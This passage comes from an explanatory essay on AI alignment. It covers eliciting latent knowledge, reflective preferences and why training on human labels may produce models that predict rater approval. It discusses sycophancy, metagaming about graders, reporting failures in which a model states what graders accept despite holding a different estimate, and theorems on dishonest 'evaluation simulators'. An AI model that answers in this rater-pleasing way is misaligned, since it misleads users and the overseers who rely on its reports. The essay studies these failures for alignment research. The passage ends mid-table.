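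Christiano and colleagues aim for *narrow elicitation*, in which a model has to answer only questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what was going on. They don't propose asking it what anyone would want on reflection. Suppose a camera shows a woman who looks healthy and cheerful. Narrow questions include whether the camera is pointing at her or at a moving picture of her, whether she is an actor, and whether tiny computers are controlling some of her neurons. The model only has to avoid claiming that she is an ordinary woman having an ordinary day when she isn't, and doesn't have to explain how the situation came about.

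People cannot judge how good the distant future will be by answering narrow questions about it, so the proposal breaks that judgment into small steps. A person considers the versions of herself that might exist tomorrow, depending on what her AI does today, such as whether it locks the door tonight. She asks narrow questions about each version, such as whether that version was harmed or missed a meal, and picks the one she would most trust to make decisions. That version picks a successor in the same way, and so on for a long time. The AI then chooses today's action according to how much the last person in the chain would like it. At any step the person can pick somebody else instead, for instance if she is about to die or thinks someone else would decide more wisely.

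This scheme doesn't require anyone to define "on reflection" in advance, because each person decides for herself how to go on reflecting. In the online discussion *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, ARC's side describes the aim as giving people the time, space and safety to figure out what they want, while the AI keeps their options open and leaves the moral thinking to them. The discussion also describes a simpler use of ELK, in which developers would train an AI to propose actions that people like and use ELK to tell those people what the AI knows about the consequences. If such a system knew that Maya's brother owed money to his suppliers, it would tell her and leave the decision about the loan to her. It might also ask the landlord for another month.

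The longer scheme rests on several assumptions, which Christiano and colleagues state:

- It is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while the AI gathers resources and influence that they can use later.
- People are content for AI systems to do only the basics while they make up their minds.
- The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people will say.
- The people in the chain are basically reasonable.

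Even then, small mistakes at each handover could add up. Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, since what people do now always affects who they become. That is true, but most people have not lived with a system that searches for actions their future selves will like.

Such a system might get its approval by changing the person. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who watches a ten-second advertisement made by a brilliant marketer who wants the world full of paperclips. Five years later, after much thought, she decides to devote her time to making paperclips. She can look back over the whole process and find nothing wrong, and asking her narrow questions will not reveal the manipulation. They propose comparing her with versions of herself who saw other advertisements that she would have been equally happy to watch. Nearly all of them think that a world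 of paperclips would be bad, so the AI can discount her view without knowing how the advertisement worked.

Averaging of this kind can also go wrong. If people stayed sane only in ordinary air and slowly lost their minds in every other mixture of gases, most versions of a person would be mad, and the average would mostly reflect their views. Christiano and colleagues would let the AI depart from the average when it has a good argument for doing so, for example that one situation is most like the conditions people have always lived in. Good luck raises a similar difficulty. If Maya meets the one former business partner who can tell her the truth about her brother, she may reach a conclusion almost no other version of her shares. The AI would need some way to tell that meeting from the advertisement. It would also have to answer questions about how things might have gone, including what a hostile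 party might have done, and Christiano and colleagues are unsure that ELK would provide those answers.

They also want the person who judges a possible future to be someone other than the people living in it, so that the AI gains nothing by making those people easy to please. Christiano has conceded in discussion that this may not fully work. A woman who realizes that something in her past went badly wrong may not report it if doing so would lead the AI to choose a future in which she never exists.

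The scheme still depends on predicting people. The first person in the chain can answer for herself, but everyone after her lives in a future that may never happen, so the AI has to predict whom they would choose. This is easier to check than a prediction of what someone would want on reflection, because a developer can compare some of the AI's predictions about tomorrow with what people then say. Christiano and colleagues add that the AI mostly has to know that distant people would be unhappy to find themselves powerless, and doesn't need to predict their opinions in detail. That seems reasonable while the AI is only keeping options open, but the details of those opinions matter when a decision closes options, as selling Maya's house would.

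Prediction errors are also more serious in a long chain. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which each simulated change of mind gives the next one a less realistic starting point, and models do badly without a realistic one. They tested only one step, so the size of the effect over many steps is unknown. ARC's AI might drift less, because it would reason more abstractly than a model that plays each person in turn.

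Narrow elicitation is itself an unsolved problem. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50 per cent. According to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since stopped pursuing most of the methods in the 2021 report, although its later post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returned to the problem of telling a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to. Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he describes a plan to find step-by-step explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does and use them to predict, for example, when a model will stop telling the truth. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

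Delegation also requires someone who can decide. A father who can no longer speak will not be better able to decide tomorrow. If he chose his daughter to decide for him while he still could, the AI can follow her judgment. But she may well want to decide as he would have, and then she has to ask what he would have wanted, which is the question the scheme was meant to avoid.

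## How the substitution differs from flattery, ignorance and deference

A model that answers "Maya would want to keep her savings safe" may be making the substitution. It could also be flattering somebody, working from too little information about Maya, or deferring to the rater for good reason. To tell these apart, we have to find out what the answer depends on.

### A false report or a wrong concept

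The substitution can happen in two ways. In a *reporting failure*, the model has an estimate of what the target person would endorse but states something else. For example, it infers from the letters that Maya would probably lend the money, but because graders like the opposite answer, it says she would keep it. In a *concept failure*, the model has learned to connect the words "would want on reflection" with whatever graders accept, and it has no separate estimate of what the person would endorse. When asked about the loan, it predicts which answer a grader would accept and treats that as what Maya would want on reflection.

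The blog post *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* uses trees to explain how a model could learn the wrong concept. People decide whether something is a tree by a procedure that a good fake can fool. A model that predicts what people write can use that procedure to predict what they will call a tree. What they would conclude after long study of biology is much less useful to it. Similarly, people who write about what someone else would want on reflection are often guessing, and a model that predicts their writing learns to predict the guess. Some people do write about how they changed their own minds, which is better material for learning what people want on reflection.

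According to the post, asking for the real thing in plain words only "passes the buck", because the model also interprets those words using what it has learned. Adding "I mean what she would *really* want" may achieve nothing. It might help more to leave out that phrase and describe the procedure, asking what Maya tells her brother if she reads these accounts, thinks for a month, and he then asks again. If the model now answers that she lends him the money, it was able to make the estimate all along, and the original wording led it to answer a different question.

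Only a reporting failure involves hidden knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests honesty by comparing a model's statement under pressure with its answer to a neutral prompt, which stands in for its belief. It measures accuracy separately, by comparing that belief with the truth. By these standards, a model with a reporting failure may have an accurate belief about Maya and report it dishonestly, while a model with a concept failure can be honest and still wrong about her. The neutral prompt can fail to reveal a model's belief, though, because the model may have learned to give the answer a grader would accept however anyone asks. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be if the question referred to nothing in the model's picture of the world, whereas in a concept failure the question refers to the wrong thing in that picture.

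To fix a reporting failure, developers need to get the model to report the estimate it already has, as in ELK. To fix a concept failure, they have to teach the model what the question means, perhaps with records of people who answered, learned more, thought it over and answered again. Better evidence about Maya would not fix a model that already has the right estimate but reports a different one.

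### Pleasing the user

Suppose Maya's brother asks the model what she would want, plainly hoping to hear that she would lend. Her cousin, who thinks the loan is foolish, asks the same thing. A flattering model tells the brother that she would lend and the cousin that she would refuse. The rater marks from the same one-page summary whoever is asking, so an approval predictor tells both of them that she would refuse, even though the brother hoped for the opposite.

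Researchers usually call flattery by a model *sycophancy*, but they don't agree on what the word covers. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviour by whether the model defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, about 94 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they differed a good deal over which behaviours count. Every category concerns the user, so none covers a model that tells the user something unwelcome because a separate rater would accept it.

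Narrower definitions of sycophancy have the same gap. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) requires three things: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope; the model shifts towards it; and the shift makes the answer less sound, for instance by leaving out a needed correction. A model that tells the brother Maya would refuse has not shifted towards his cue, so its answer is not sycophantic by this definition. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the user's stated belief, not as agreement itself. This is an improvement because it looks at the cause, but it still doesn't count the approval predictor as sycophantic, since the predictor would answer that Maya would refuse even without the brother's hopes.

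A test that presents the question from both sides would also miss the substitution. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave models matched accounts of a quarrel, one from each party, and counted a model as morally sycophantic if it told both that they were not at fault. A model could pass such a test perfectly, giving the brother and the cousin the same answer, and still be predicting what the rater will accept.

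Some proposed American laws define sycophancy by its effects. Ye and colleagues quote a California bill about behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". That definition could cover the substitution if Maya is the user, but it would also cover many other kinds of bad advice. It would not clearly protect a father who can no longer speak when his daughter is using the model.

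### Too little evidence, or good evidence from the rater

Suppose the model has never seen Maya's letters and has only the summary the rater has. It answers that she would keep her savings because most people in her position would. This is ignorance, and reading the letters could correct it. Even without the letters, such a model can differ from an approval predictor. If most people like Maya would lend to a brother but raters think that is reckless, the model that repeats the typical preference answers that she would lend, while the approval predictor answers that she would keep her savings.

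Researchers who study flattery often rule out ignorance in advance. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) used sums and simple facts, and analysed only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no view. *PRISM-X* (2026) scores sycophancy and reliance on stereotypes about the user as separate traits. Maya's case has no answer key, so a tester has to add the letters and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the tester can ask the model what the letters reveal about her brother. A model that describes the old debt of care has at least read the letters, though it may still be bad at working out what follows from them.

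A model can also agree with the rater because the rater knows something. Suppose the rater is Maya's oldest friend, who has watched her turn down her brother's requests before. As calculated earlier, the letters and the facts in the summary put the odds that Maya would lend at 2.5 to 1. Suppose the friend is five times as likely to expect a refusal if Maya would in fact refuse as she is if Maya would lend. When the friend predicts a refusal, the odds become

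2.5 × (1/5) = 0.5,

a probability of one in three that Maya would lend. The model should now answer that she would refuse. If it then learned that the "friend" had confused Maya with another woman, it should go back to 71 per cent. An approval predictor would not change its answer, because the rater would still accept the same one.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure this difference without knowing the right answer. The researchers ask a model for a probability in three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed third party's opinion, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. The third party's opinion may be evidence, so they count only the extra shift for the user as sycophancy. Their experiments concerned users, but one could attribute the opinion to the grader instead. If the grader and the third party had both read only the summary,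 the grader's "no" would be no better evidence about Maya than the third party's, and any extra shift would have to come from the grader's role.

Much of what looks like flattery may be too much trust in whatever the prompt contains. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four frontier models factual questions together with a false claim. The models followed the claim more often when it seemed to come from a credible outside source than when it came from the user. Whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer made little difference. This is evidence against the models simply trying to please the user, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the grader, because the models expected a score in both conditions. The questions also had known answers, unlike questions about what a person would want on reflection.

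Trust and the substitution become harder to separate when a model uses one person's wishes to infer another's. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this "belief transfer". The researchers trained a model on documents about an invented European rule on how to write code. The model then reasoned that OpenAI's leadership would want its code to follow the rule, so the researchers could not tell whether it was serving the leadership or the rule. Similarly, a model that learns that raters favour caution may conclude that Maya does too. Its new answer would be an honest estimate of what she wants, though perhaps a bad one. The researchers avoid the confusion by giving the two authorities opposite preferences and seeing which one the model follows.

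### Gentle wording and thoughts about the grader

An endorsement predictor can phrase an answer to please someone while still basing its verdict on what that person would endorse. For example, it might tell Maya that her worry about money is natural and that her brother is lucky to have her, and then tell her that she would lend him the $80,000 and not expect it back.

Common measures of sycophancy do not separate a model's manner from its answer well. Klem and Peters, following an existing benchmark, count softened criticism as a form of social sycophancy, but the experts in Ye and colleagues' survey rated a deferential tone close to neutral. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite online replies that told people they had behaved badly, so that the replies acknowledged the other person's point of view. The rewrites scored as considerably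 more sycophantic, although 97.9 per cent kept the original verdict. In a separate experiment, people rated such rewrites of human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, so raters' approval can change a model's manner without changing its answer.

Gentle wording becomes a problem when it leaves the reader with a different belief. "You might feel more comfortable keeping some of it back" is kind, but Maya would not learn from it that she would lend the whole sum. Isley and colleagues found that telling models to be more receptive can make them more deferential, but that having them settle their own judgment first largely avoided this.

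A model may also think about the grader and then ignore what it thought. It might write in its reasoning that the rater has seen only the summary and will probably mark down an answer in favour of lending, but still answer that Maya would lend. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the story of the task. Højmark and colleagues explain that a model can metagame without following the grader's preferences, and can also follow them without metagaming. A model is making the substitution if a different belief about the grader would have changed its answer.

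It is also hard to tell from an answer's text what caused it. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the models' text identified the mode 57.8 per cent of the time, although the modes were easy to tell apart inside the model.

### When Maya is the rater

When a chatbot user rates a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the user, the rater and the person whose wishes the model is meant to predict can all be the same person. Suppose Maya asks what she would want on reflection and rates the reply that evening. Her rating may not match the judgment she would make after a month with the accounts.

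This evening she believes in the restaurant. She would love to hear that on reflection she would lend the money and expect it back within five years, and she would accept this as true of herself, so a flatterer and an approval predictor would both tell her this. An endorsement predictor would answer that she would lend the money and expect to lose it. The difference matters a good deal because she is 58 and planning her retirement. The cheerful reply meets all three of Li and colleagues' conditions, so their definition covers the substitution here, but only as a case of sycophancy.

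An approval predictor and a flatterer give Maya different answers when she would accept something she doesn't like. If she has always thought of herself as selfish, she might accept that she would keep the money, although it hurts to read, so an approval predictor tells her that she would. A flatterer tells her that she is far too generous to keep it, and happens to be right that she would lend it.

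A model is not always wrong to move towards what Maya says, since she knows more about herself than anyone else does. If she mentions that she has wanted to repay her brother for years, an endorsement predictor should take that into account. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) warn in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that tests in which users describe themselves may confuse sycophancy with such personalisation.

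One remedy is to collect Maya's rating after the month instead of that evening, but what the model tells her in the meantime can change her mind. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a user who states a belief and receives examples chosen to fit it. If the user takes them for a fair sample of the world, she grows more confident without getting any closer to the truth, even if she reasons perfectly. A model that spends the month telling Maya about family restaurants that prospered could persuade her of its first, flattering answer, and she would then rate that answer highly. The delay helps only if the reflection procedure limits what the model may show her.

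### What each answer depends on

In this table, Maya, the user, and the rater are three different people, and the rater has not read the letters unless otherwise noted.

| Behaviour | What the answer depends on | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement prediction | Evidence about what Maya would endorse | New evidence about Maya |
| Substitution by reporting failure | What the rater will accept, despite a different estimate of Maya | A rater who has read the letters, or training that gets the model to state its estimate |
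| Substitution by concept failure | What the rater will accept, which the model treats as the meaning of the question | A rater who has read the letters, or training that teaches the intended meaning |
| Flattery | What the user hopes to hear | A user with different hopes |
| Repeating the typical preference | What most people in Maya's position want | Access to the letters |
| Deference to a well-informed rater | Evidence about Maya, including the rater's opinion | Learning that the rater knows nothing about her |
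| Softened wording | Evidence about Maya for the verdict, and the reader's feelings for the tone | New evidence for the verdict, a different reader for the tone |
| Thinking about the grader and ignoring it | Evidence about Maya | New evidence about Maya, but not a different grader |

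## Why training on human labels favours predicting the rater

Suppose a developer wants to train an endorsement predictor. She collects questions about what many different people would want on reflection, has raters answer them, and trains a model to give the same answers, which are called *labels*. A short argument suggests that she will get an approval predictor instead, even if her raters are careful and honest.

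1. Labels come from raters. Facts about the target person affect a label only through what the rater sees and concludes.
2. So a model that predicts the rater can match the labels at least as well as a model that predicts the person, and it matches them better wherever raters err in a regular way.
3. Raters do err in regular ways about what people would want on reflection.
4. A capable model can learn what those errors are.
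5. Training favours whatever matches the labels better, unless some other feature of the training outweighs the difference.

The first step only describes how the developer collects her data. The third is hard to deny. Raters who work from one-page summaries keep missing whatever the summaries leave out, and summaries tend to omit the same sorts of thing, such as who once looked after whom. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) also cites some evidence from tasks other than reflective preferences, where models imitate human mistakes or write false claims that people would rate highly. The fourth step may fail for a weak model but becomes more plausible as models improve. The second and fifth need more explanation, and most of the disagreement is about the fifth.

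### Strawberries and a button

Yudkowsky explains the second step with a story about fruit, in Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. Some people want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam, and they teach it what counts as success by example. One of them, User1, puts objects on the pedestal. Another, User2, presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. Each label is the end of a chain of causes:

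strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 carries it to the pedestal → it is on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 takes it for a strawberry → User2 presses the button.

The people want the AI to learn about strawberries, but the labels record when User2 presses a button. If the learner understands the whole causal chain from the strawberry on the pedestal to the button press, the concept that best fits the labels is "whatever gets the button pressed". That concept takes the earlier links into account, because a strawberry on the pedestal is one of the things that make User2 press the button. The concept "strawberry" can't account for anything that happens later in the chain. For example, if User2 slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, the banana peel explains the label, which no fact about strawberries can do. If the examples include a few convincing plastic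 strawberries, the best way of sorting them will include a model of what makes a person believe she is looking at a strawberry.

The chain for Maya's loan is similar:

Maya's memories and loyalties influence her letters and circumstances, which a one-page summary describes. The rater reads the summary, reaches a conclusion and gives a label based on it.

A real strawberry helps cause the button press, but what Maya would endorse after a month with the accounts does not help cause the label about her, because that month usually never happens. The label matches what she would endorse on reflection only if the summary the rater reads includes the facts behind her endorsement, or if she happens to want what the rater expects most people to want.

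Yudkowsky worries that the problem may not appear at first. An AI that understands strawberries but not User2 will learn the intended concept and pass people's tests. If it later comes to understand User2's psychology, the unintended concept will begin to fit the labels better. So good behaviour in a weaker model is limited evidence about a stronger one trained the same way.

Arbital discusses several remedies. The AI could stay very close to the labelled examples, for example by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. It could also ask people which concept they meant, but it would have to ask in words. If it instead tests the question by making a plastic strawberry, User2 presses the button, which supports the wrong answer. Sending Maya's rater two answers to see which kind she wanted would have the same problem, because her marks would favour the approval predictor.

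Developers might instead forbid the AI to explain the labels by referring to User2. Yudkowsky worries that the AI could then model her anyway, as some very complicated "property" of the object on the pedestal. In Maya's case, the workaround could be quite simple. A model that may not refer to raters could learn that people in general are cautious with money, and so attribute the raters' caution to every target person. Yudkowsky doesn't think the problem is hopeless. For instance, developers might limit how complicated the strawberry concept can become once the AI has learned it well enough.

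Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, makes the same point about examples of any kind. The explanation that best fits the examples people give is "the things the humans would give as examples". He had hoped to avoid this by having the AI treat each example as someone's attempt to point at something. If someone offers only real strawberries, although plastic ones would fool her, she presumably doesn't mean plastic ones. But the AI has to know that the one pointing is the human being, not the whole process that produces the examples, including its mistakes. To tell it that, the developers must again point at something and hope the AI picks out the right thing.

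### A thousand labels

To see how large the advantage can be, suppose the developer has 1,000 yes-or-no questions about people like Maya, each with a right answer. On 900 of them, the rater's label matches what the person would endorse. On 80, it differs predictably, because raters answer no whenever someone would knowingly give a large sum to a relative. On the last 20, the rater misread the question or clicked the wrong box, which nobody could have predicted.

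The endorsement predictor matches 900 labels. The approval predictor matches 980, because it also gets the 80 that follow the raters' rule. Suppose that each predictor gives its own answer a probability of 0.95 and the other answer 0.05. A common training penalty is the *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label. That comes to 0.0513 for a match and 2.9957 for a miss, so the average penalties are

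endorsement predictor: (900 × 0.0513 + 100 × 2.9957) / 1,000 ≈ 0.346

approval predictor: (980 × 0.0513 + 20 × 2.9957) / 1,000 ≈ 0.110.

The slips add the same loss to both predictors, so the whole difference comes from the 80 regular errors. Lowering the endorsement predictor's confidence hardly helps. If each predictor used the confidence level that best fit its record, 0.90 for the endorsement predictor and 0.98 for the other, their average losses would be 0.325 and 0.098.

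Log loss is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster does best by stating the probabilities she believes. Friedl and colleagues point out that such rules take the true outcome as an input. The developer has only raters' labels to use as that outcome, so the rule rewards an honest forecast of the label a rater will give.

Suppose she somehow finds and removes the 80 regular errors. Both predictors then match 900 of the remaining 920 labels, so which predictor she gets depends on which one training would have favoured before it used any labels. Bayesians call this preference a prior, and machine-learning researchers call it an *inductive bias*.

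Suppose that nine of the regular errors get back in. Each costs the endorsement predictor 2.944 more than it costs the approval predictor, so the total is

9 × 2.944 ≈ 26.5.

A *nat* is the natural-logarithm version of the bit, and 26.5 nats is about 38 bits. To end up as probable as the rater predictor, the endorsement predictor must have been favoured beforehand by about 320 billion to one.

A prior can be lopsided enough to outweigh this. If training favours short descriptions, and each extra bit halves a model's chances, a description 38 bits shorter would make up the difference. Five letters of ordinary text take up more space than that on a computer. Steiner compares teaching an ancient Roman about horses and about potassium-40. "Equus" takes only a dozen or so bits because the Roman already has the concept, while potassium-40 needs a long explanation even though it isn't physically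 very complicated. If a model has a short internal code for "what she would endorse" and a long one for "what this rater would accept", the endorsement predictor could easily start more than 38 bits ahead.

However, the head start stays the same size while the errors accumulate. Nine regular errors take about 113 labels to accumulate if 80 in every 1,000 labels contain one, and about 900,000 labels if only one in 100,000 does.

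Real training adjusts one network in small steps rather than comparing two finished models. The approval predictor is also not the only model that can match 980 labels. An endorsement predictor can do so if its one error is to predict that nobody would knowingly give a large sum to a relative. It would be wrong about Maya's loan, but on other subjects, where raters make different mistakes, it would still base its predictions on the evidence about her. Training could easily produce a mixed model like this, which predicts the raters' verdict wherever the labels exposed a difference from the person's, and the person's verdict elsewhere.

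### Two theorems about imperfect and perfect feedback

Friedl and colleagues state part of this argument mathematically. In their setting, a model answers a question, and an evaluator gives it 1 point if the answer is the one the evaluator thinks most likely, and 0 otherwise. They call a model *robustly capable* if it gets the best available expected score however circumstances change. The evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* when, given everything the model can observe, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. The 80 regular errors are learnable mistakes, and the 20 slips are not.

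Their first theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. Call the most likely truth y* and the evaluator's most likely verdict y_E. In a learnable mistake these differ and y_E earns the higher expected score, so a model that maximizes that score must answer y_E, even though it assigns y* a higher probability of being true. This settles only what the model does on questions where the evaluator errs. An endorsement predictor with a patch for the raters' errors would also answer y_E there, so the proof doesn't show how such a model would treat new kinds of mistakes.

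The second theorem is about an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In Friedl and colleagues' example, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect. If all her labels are right, "predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer will conclude" get the same score in training. The two strategies give different answers only on code with a flaw too subtle for her to find. If the training method is *indifferent* between robustly capable models, meaning that for all the developers know it could produce any model that does perfectly in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator.

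The theorem shows that a method indifferent among perfect scorers is not guaranteed to produce an honest model. The "impossibility" in the paper's title refers only to that guarantee, and the theorem gives no probability that such a method will fail. It also doesn't cover methods that favour some perfect scorers over others, for instance because of how they work internally.

The results also depend on assumptions beyond the one already mentioned, that each question refers to a single shared variable. The scoring rule assumes that the evaluator has a correct model of the world and lacks only information, which Friedl and colleagues admit is too optimistic. The first theorem holds for almost all settings with one decision and one score, provided that two further conditions are met:

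- The best way of answering depends on the circumstances, so that no single policy is best everywhere.
- The answer affects nothing except the score.

The second condition holds when a rater in an office marks answers about a stranger, but not when a model tells Maya what she would want, because hearing the answer may change what she wants. Real models also fall short of the best possible score, and training does not teach a model to copy rater mistakes it cannot predict.

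Friedl and colleagues argue that correct feedback rewards honesty in training. They imagine a football referee who gets a reward for every call that an infallible video review confirms. His best policy is to make the call he thinks is most likely right, even if he is wrong about how far to trust his linesmen. The remaining danger is how the model behaves on questions where it gets no such feedback.

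A developer cannot confirm that labels for reflective preferences are perfect, because she would need to know what each person would endorse after the reflection procedure, and asking people afterwards gives only limited evidence of that. She therefore cannot tell which theorem describes her situation. If the first does, every model that does as well as possible will copy her raters' mistakes. If the second does, the simulator is a risk. The first seems more likely, since raters share many assumptions about what sensible people want.

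### A concept the model may already have

One reply is that a language model has already learned to predict a vast amount of writing by and about people before it is trained on raters' labels. John Wentworth argues in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that such a model may already have the concept the developers want, in a form that later training can easily use.

Wentworth uses trees as a comparison. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the information about its trees, but nothing in it would identify them. Neural networks trained to predict things do identify trees, often with a single neuron or a single direction in their internal activity. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary that keeps the information about a clump of atoms that matters to things far away and drops details such as the position of each molecule. A network with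 limited capacity needs such summaries. He thinks "human" is another natural abstraction, and that what humans value is part of the information in it, as branching patterns are part of the information about trees. He put the chance that a broad class of predictive systems contains a simple representation of human values at about 70 per cent.

If the model already has a concept of human values, the labels only have to point to it. The developers' data is a proxy for what people value, and the model would use that concept as a proxy for the data. In the worked example's terms, the endorsement predictor would start with a large lead.

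Wentworth acknowledged that this route needs labels good enough to point to the right concept, but so noisy or so few that the model never works out how the developers collected them. He said this window "may not even exist". He put the chance of success by this route at 10 to 20 per cent if the simple representation exists, and the overall chance at about 10 per cent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He expected failure to come mainly from the developers' own trial and error. Developers who try many training methods and keep the ones that seem to work are also selecting for models that look right to them.

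*What Values May an AI Learn?* gives a more pessimistic account of which concept training would pick out. It describes a hypothetical chatbot with a separate part, the *critic*, that learns to predict reward from the system's internal thoughts. The critic might learn to favour honesty by checking the text against what the system believes. It could just as easily learn to check the text against what the user believes, which predicts reward better. When a false statement earns a high score because the user believes it, or a true one earns a low score because the user thinks it false, training weakens the first check but not the second.

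The essay next considers a concept very close to reflective endorsement, in which "what the human wants" means what she would like if she knew all the consequences of the system's actions. This is more complicated than whether she will like a piece of text and predicts the reward less well, so training favours predicting whether she will like the text. However, the imagined critic starts from scratch, while the essay acknowledges that current language models start from human reasoning, which probably explains much of why they are mostly nice. It leaves open how long this will last as reinforcement learning plays a larger part.

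Maya's case depends on which concept the model has learned. Wentworth's 70 per cent is about human values in general. What one particular woman would approve of after a month with some accounts is a more specialised concept, and the model may have learned it mostly from people's guesses about each other. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* describes a related danger. Suppose a model has learned how people reason and use words, including their biases, and uses that knowledge to interpret questions. The simplest way to do this may be to copy people's mistakes along with their language. The model would then behave like a simulator even though it was never rewarded for a wrong label.

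Pretraining is a good reason to doubt that a few hundred labels will teach a model to predict raters' approval, but a weaker one when hundreds of thousands of labels repeat the same mistake.

### Removing errors, or forgiving them

Developers can also try to keep raters' errors from changing which model training favours. Christiano and colleagues think this is probably easier than the problem that remains when the data is perfect. They reason that if training favours the honest model when there are no errors, it will still do so when there are few enough. In the worked example, a head start of 27 nats would keep the honest model favoured despite nine regular errors, but not ten. They suggest four ways to stay within the margin.

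The first is to penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong. The developer generates an alternative answer and gives the original a penalty of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise. Small arbitrary differences between raters then stop mattering. But few predictions are unambiguously worse than others. If the diamond does stay in the vault, it isn't clear that a model which gave this a 10 per cent chance was wrong. Maya's rater, by contrast, is quite confident that "she would lend the money and expect to lose it" is the worse answer, and so would still penalise it.

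A second approach has an AI critic point out ways in which the rater might be mistaken. The critic can often leave her too unsure to judge without doing harm, as long as enough confident judgments remain. Christiano and colleagues expect the critic's job to be fairly easy, because an AI that can predict both the truth and the human verdict must have a good model of why they differ. This approach suits Maya's case best, because a critic could show her rater the passage about the debt of care. It would help less with errors that come from the rater's general view of what people are like, because no passage in the letters plainly contradicts that view.

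Third, developers could use fewer labels. If 10,000 labels are enough to train the honest model, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is acceptable, whereas a billion labels would require a rate of about one in a billion. But the methods that make learning more efficient must not also help the simulator. One way to learn quickly is to let the part of the model that answers questions share machinery with the part that predicts the world. The predictive part already contains a good model of people, so this may make it easy to answer by simulating them.

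The last suggestion is to find the few labels that cause the problem. If developers have some questions on which the honest model and the simulator would disagree, they can calculate which training examples most affect the answers to those questions, then remove those examples or relabel them more carefully. To get such questions for reflective preferences, developers would have to find people who had gone through the reflection procedure and reached conclusions that nobody expected.

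*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* describes methods that do without raters' labels. They look for a set of true-or-false answers that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. These methods may go wrong if the data contains another feature that is more salient to the model than truth and people don't notice it. For questions about Maya and people like her, that feature might be "what a cautious friend would advise", which also gives consistent and predictable answers.

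### Making the honest answer cheaper

Even perfect labels only produce a tie between the honest model and the simulator, so some researchers have looked for ways to make training favour the honest model. Christiano proposed a method that combines three ideas, the first of which addresses an advantage the simulator may have. A model that predicts a world with people in it already contains a detailed picture of people, so the simulator only needs an instruction to look up what one of them would answer. The honest model needs rules for translating its picture of the world into ordinary language. In Christiano's illustration, the instruction takes 1,000 bits and the rules take 10,000.

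Christiano would train one model with two outputs, an honest answer and a prediction of the human answer, and settle the rules for both before the model has learned how people answer questions. The model then learns about people on the condition that the two outputs agree on a set of questions that people get right. This condition already contains most of what there is to know about how people use language, so the model needs about 10,000 fewer bits to describe them. The total cost of the rules is

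1,000 + 10,000 − 10,000 = 1,000 bits,

the same as for the simulator alone.

The second idea is to break this tie with a more careful labelling process, which might use extra recordings, several people and help from AI systems. Correcting some of the ordinary raters' mistakes rules out a simulator of those raters. A simulator of the careful process would still fit the labels, but it is more complicated than the honest model, at 2,000 bits in the illustration, so training should favour the honest model. For questions about Maya, the careful process could have raters read all sixty pages, or interview people who had gone through the reflection procedure.

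The developers try to keep errors that the model could foresee out of the training labels. If a rater miscounts the chairs in a room because one is hidden, and the model doesn't know about the hidden chair either, the wrong label gives no advantage to a model that predicts the rater.

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which grew out of work with Christiano, describes several ways the first idea can fail. The method lets a model impose a condition on itself using almost no extra bits, and a rival model could impose a different one. For example, it could require one half of each training input to be predictable from the other half. That condition might save so many bits, including most of those needed to encode information about language, that the honest rules could save no more.

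One fix is to require agreement on every possible question that people ought to understand, not just those in the training data. But the easiest way to meet that requirement is to suppose that people understand nothing, so that it never applies. The essay calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and describes it as basically fatal to that version of the proposal.

Christiano and colleagues also examine several *regularizers*, which are extra penalties that depend on how a model works and not only on its answers. For each one, they find a version of the diamond story in which a human simulator could still beat a direct translator.

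| Training penalises | Why this should count against the human simulator | How the simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
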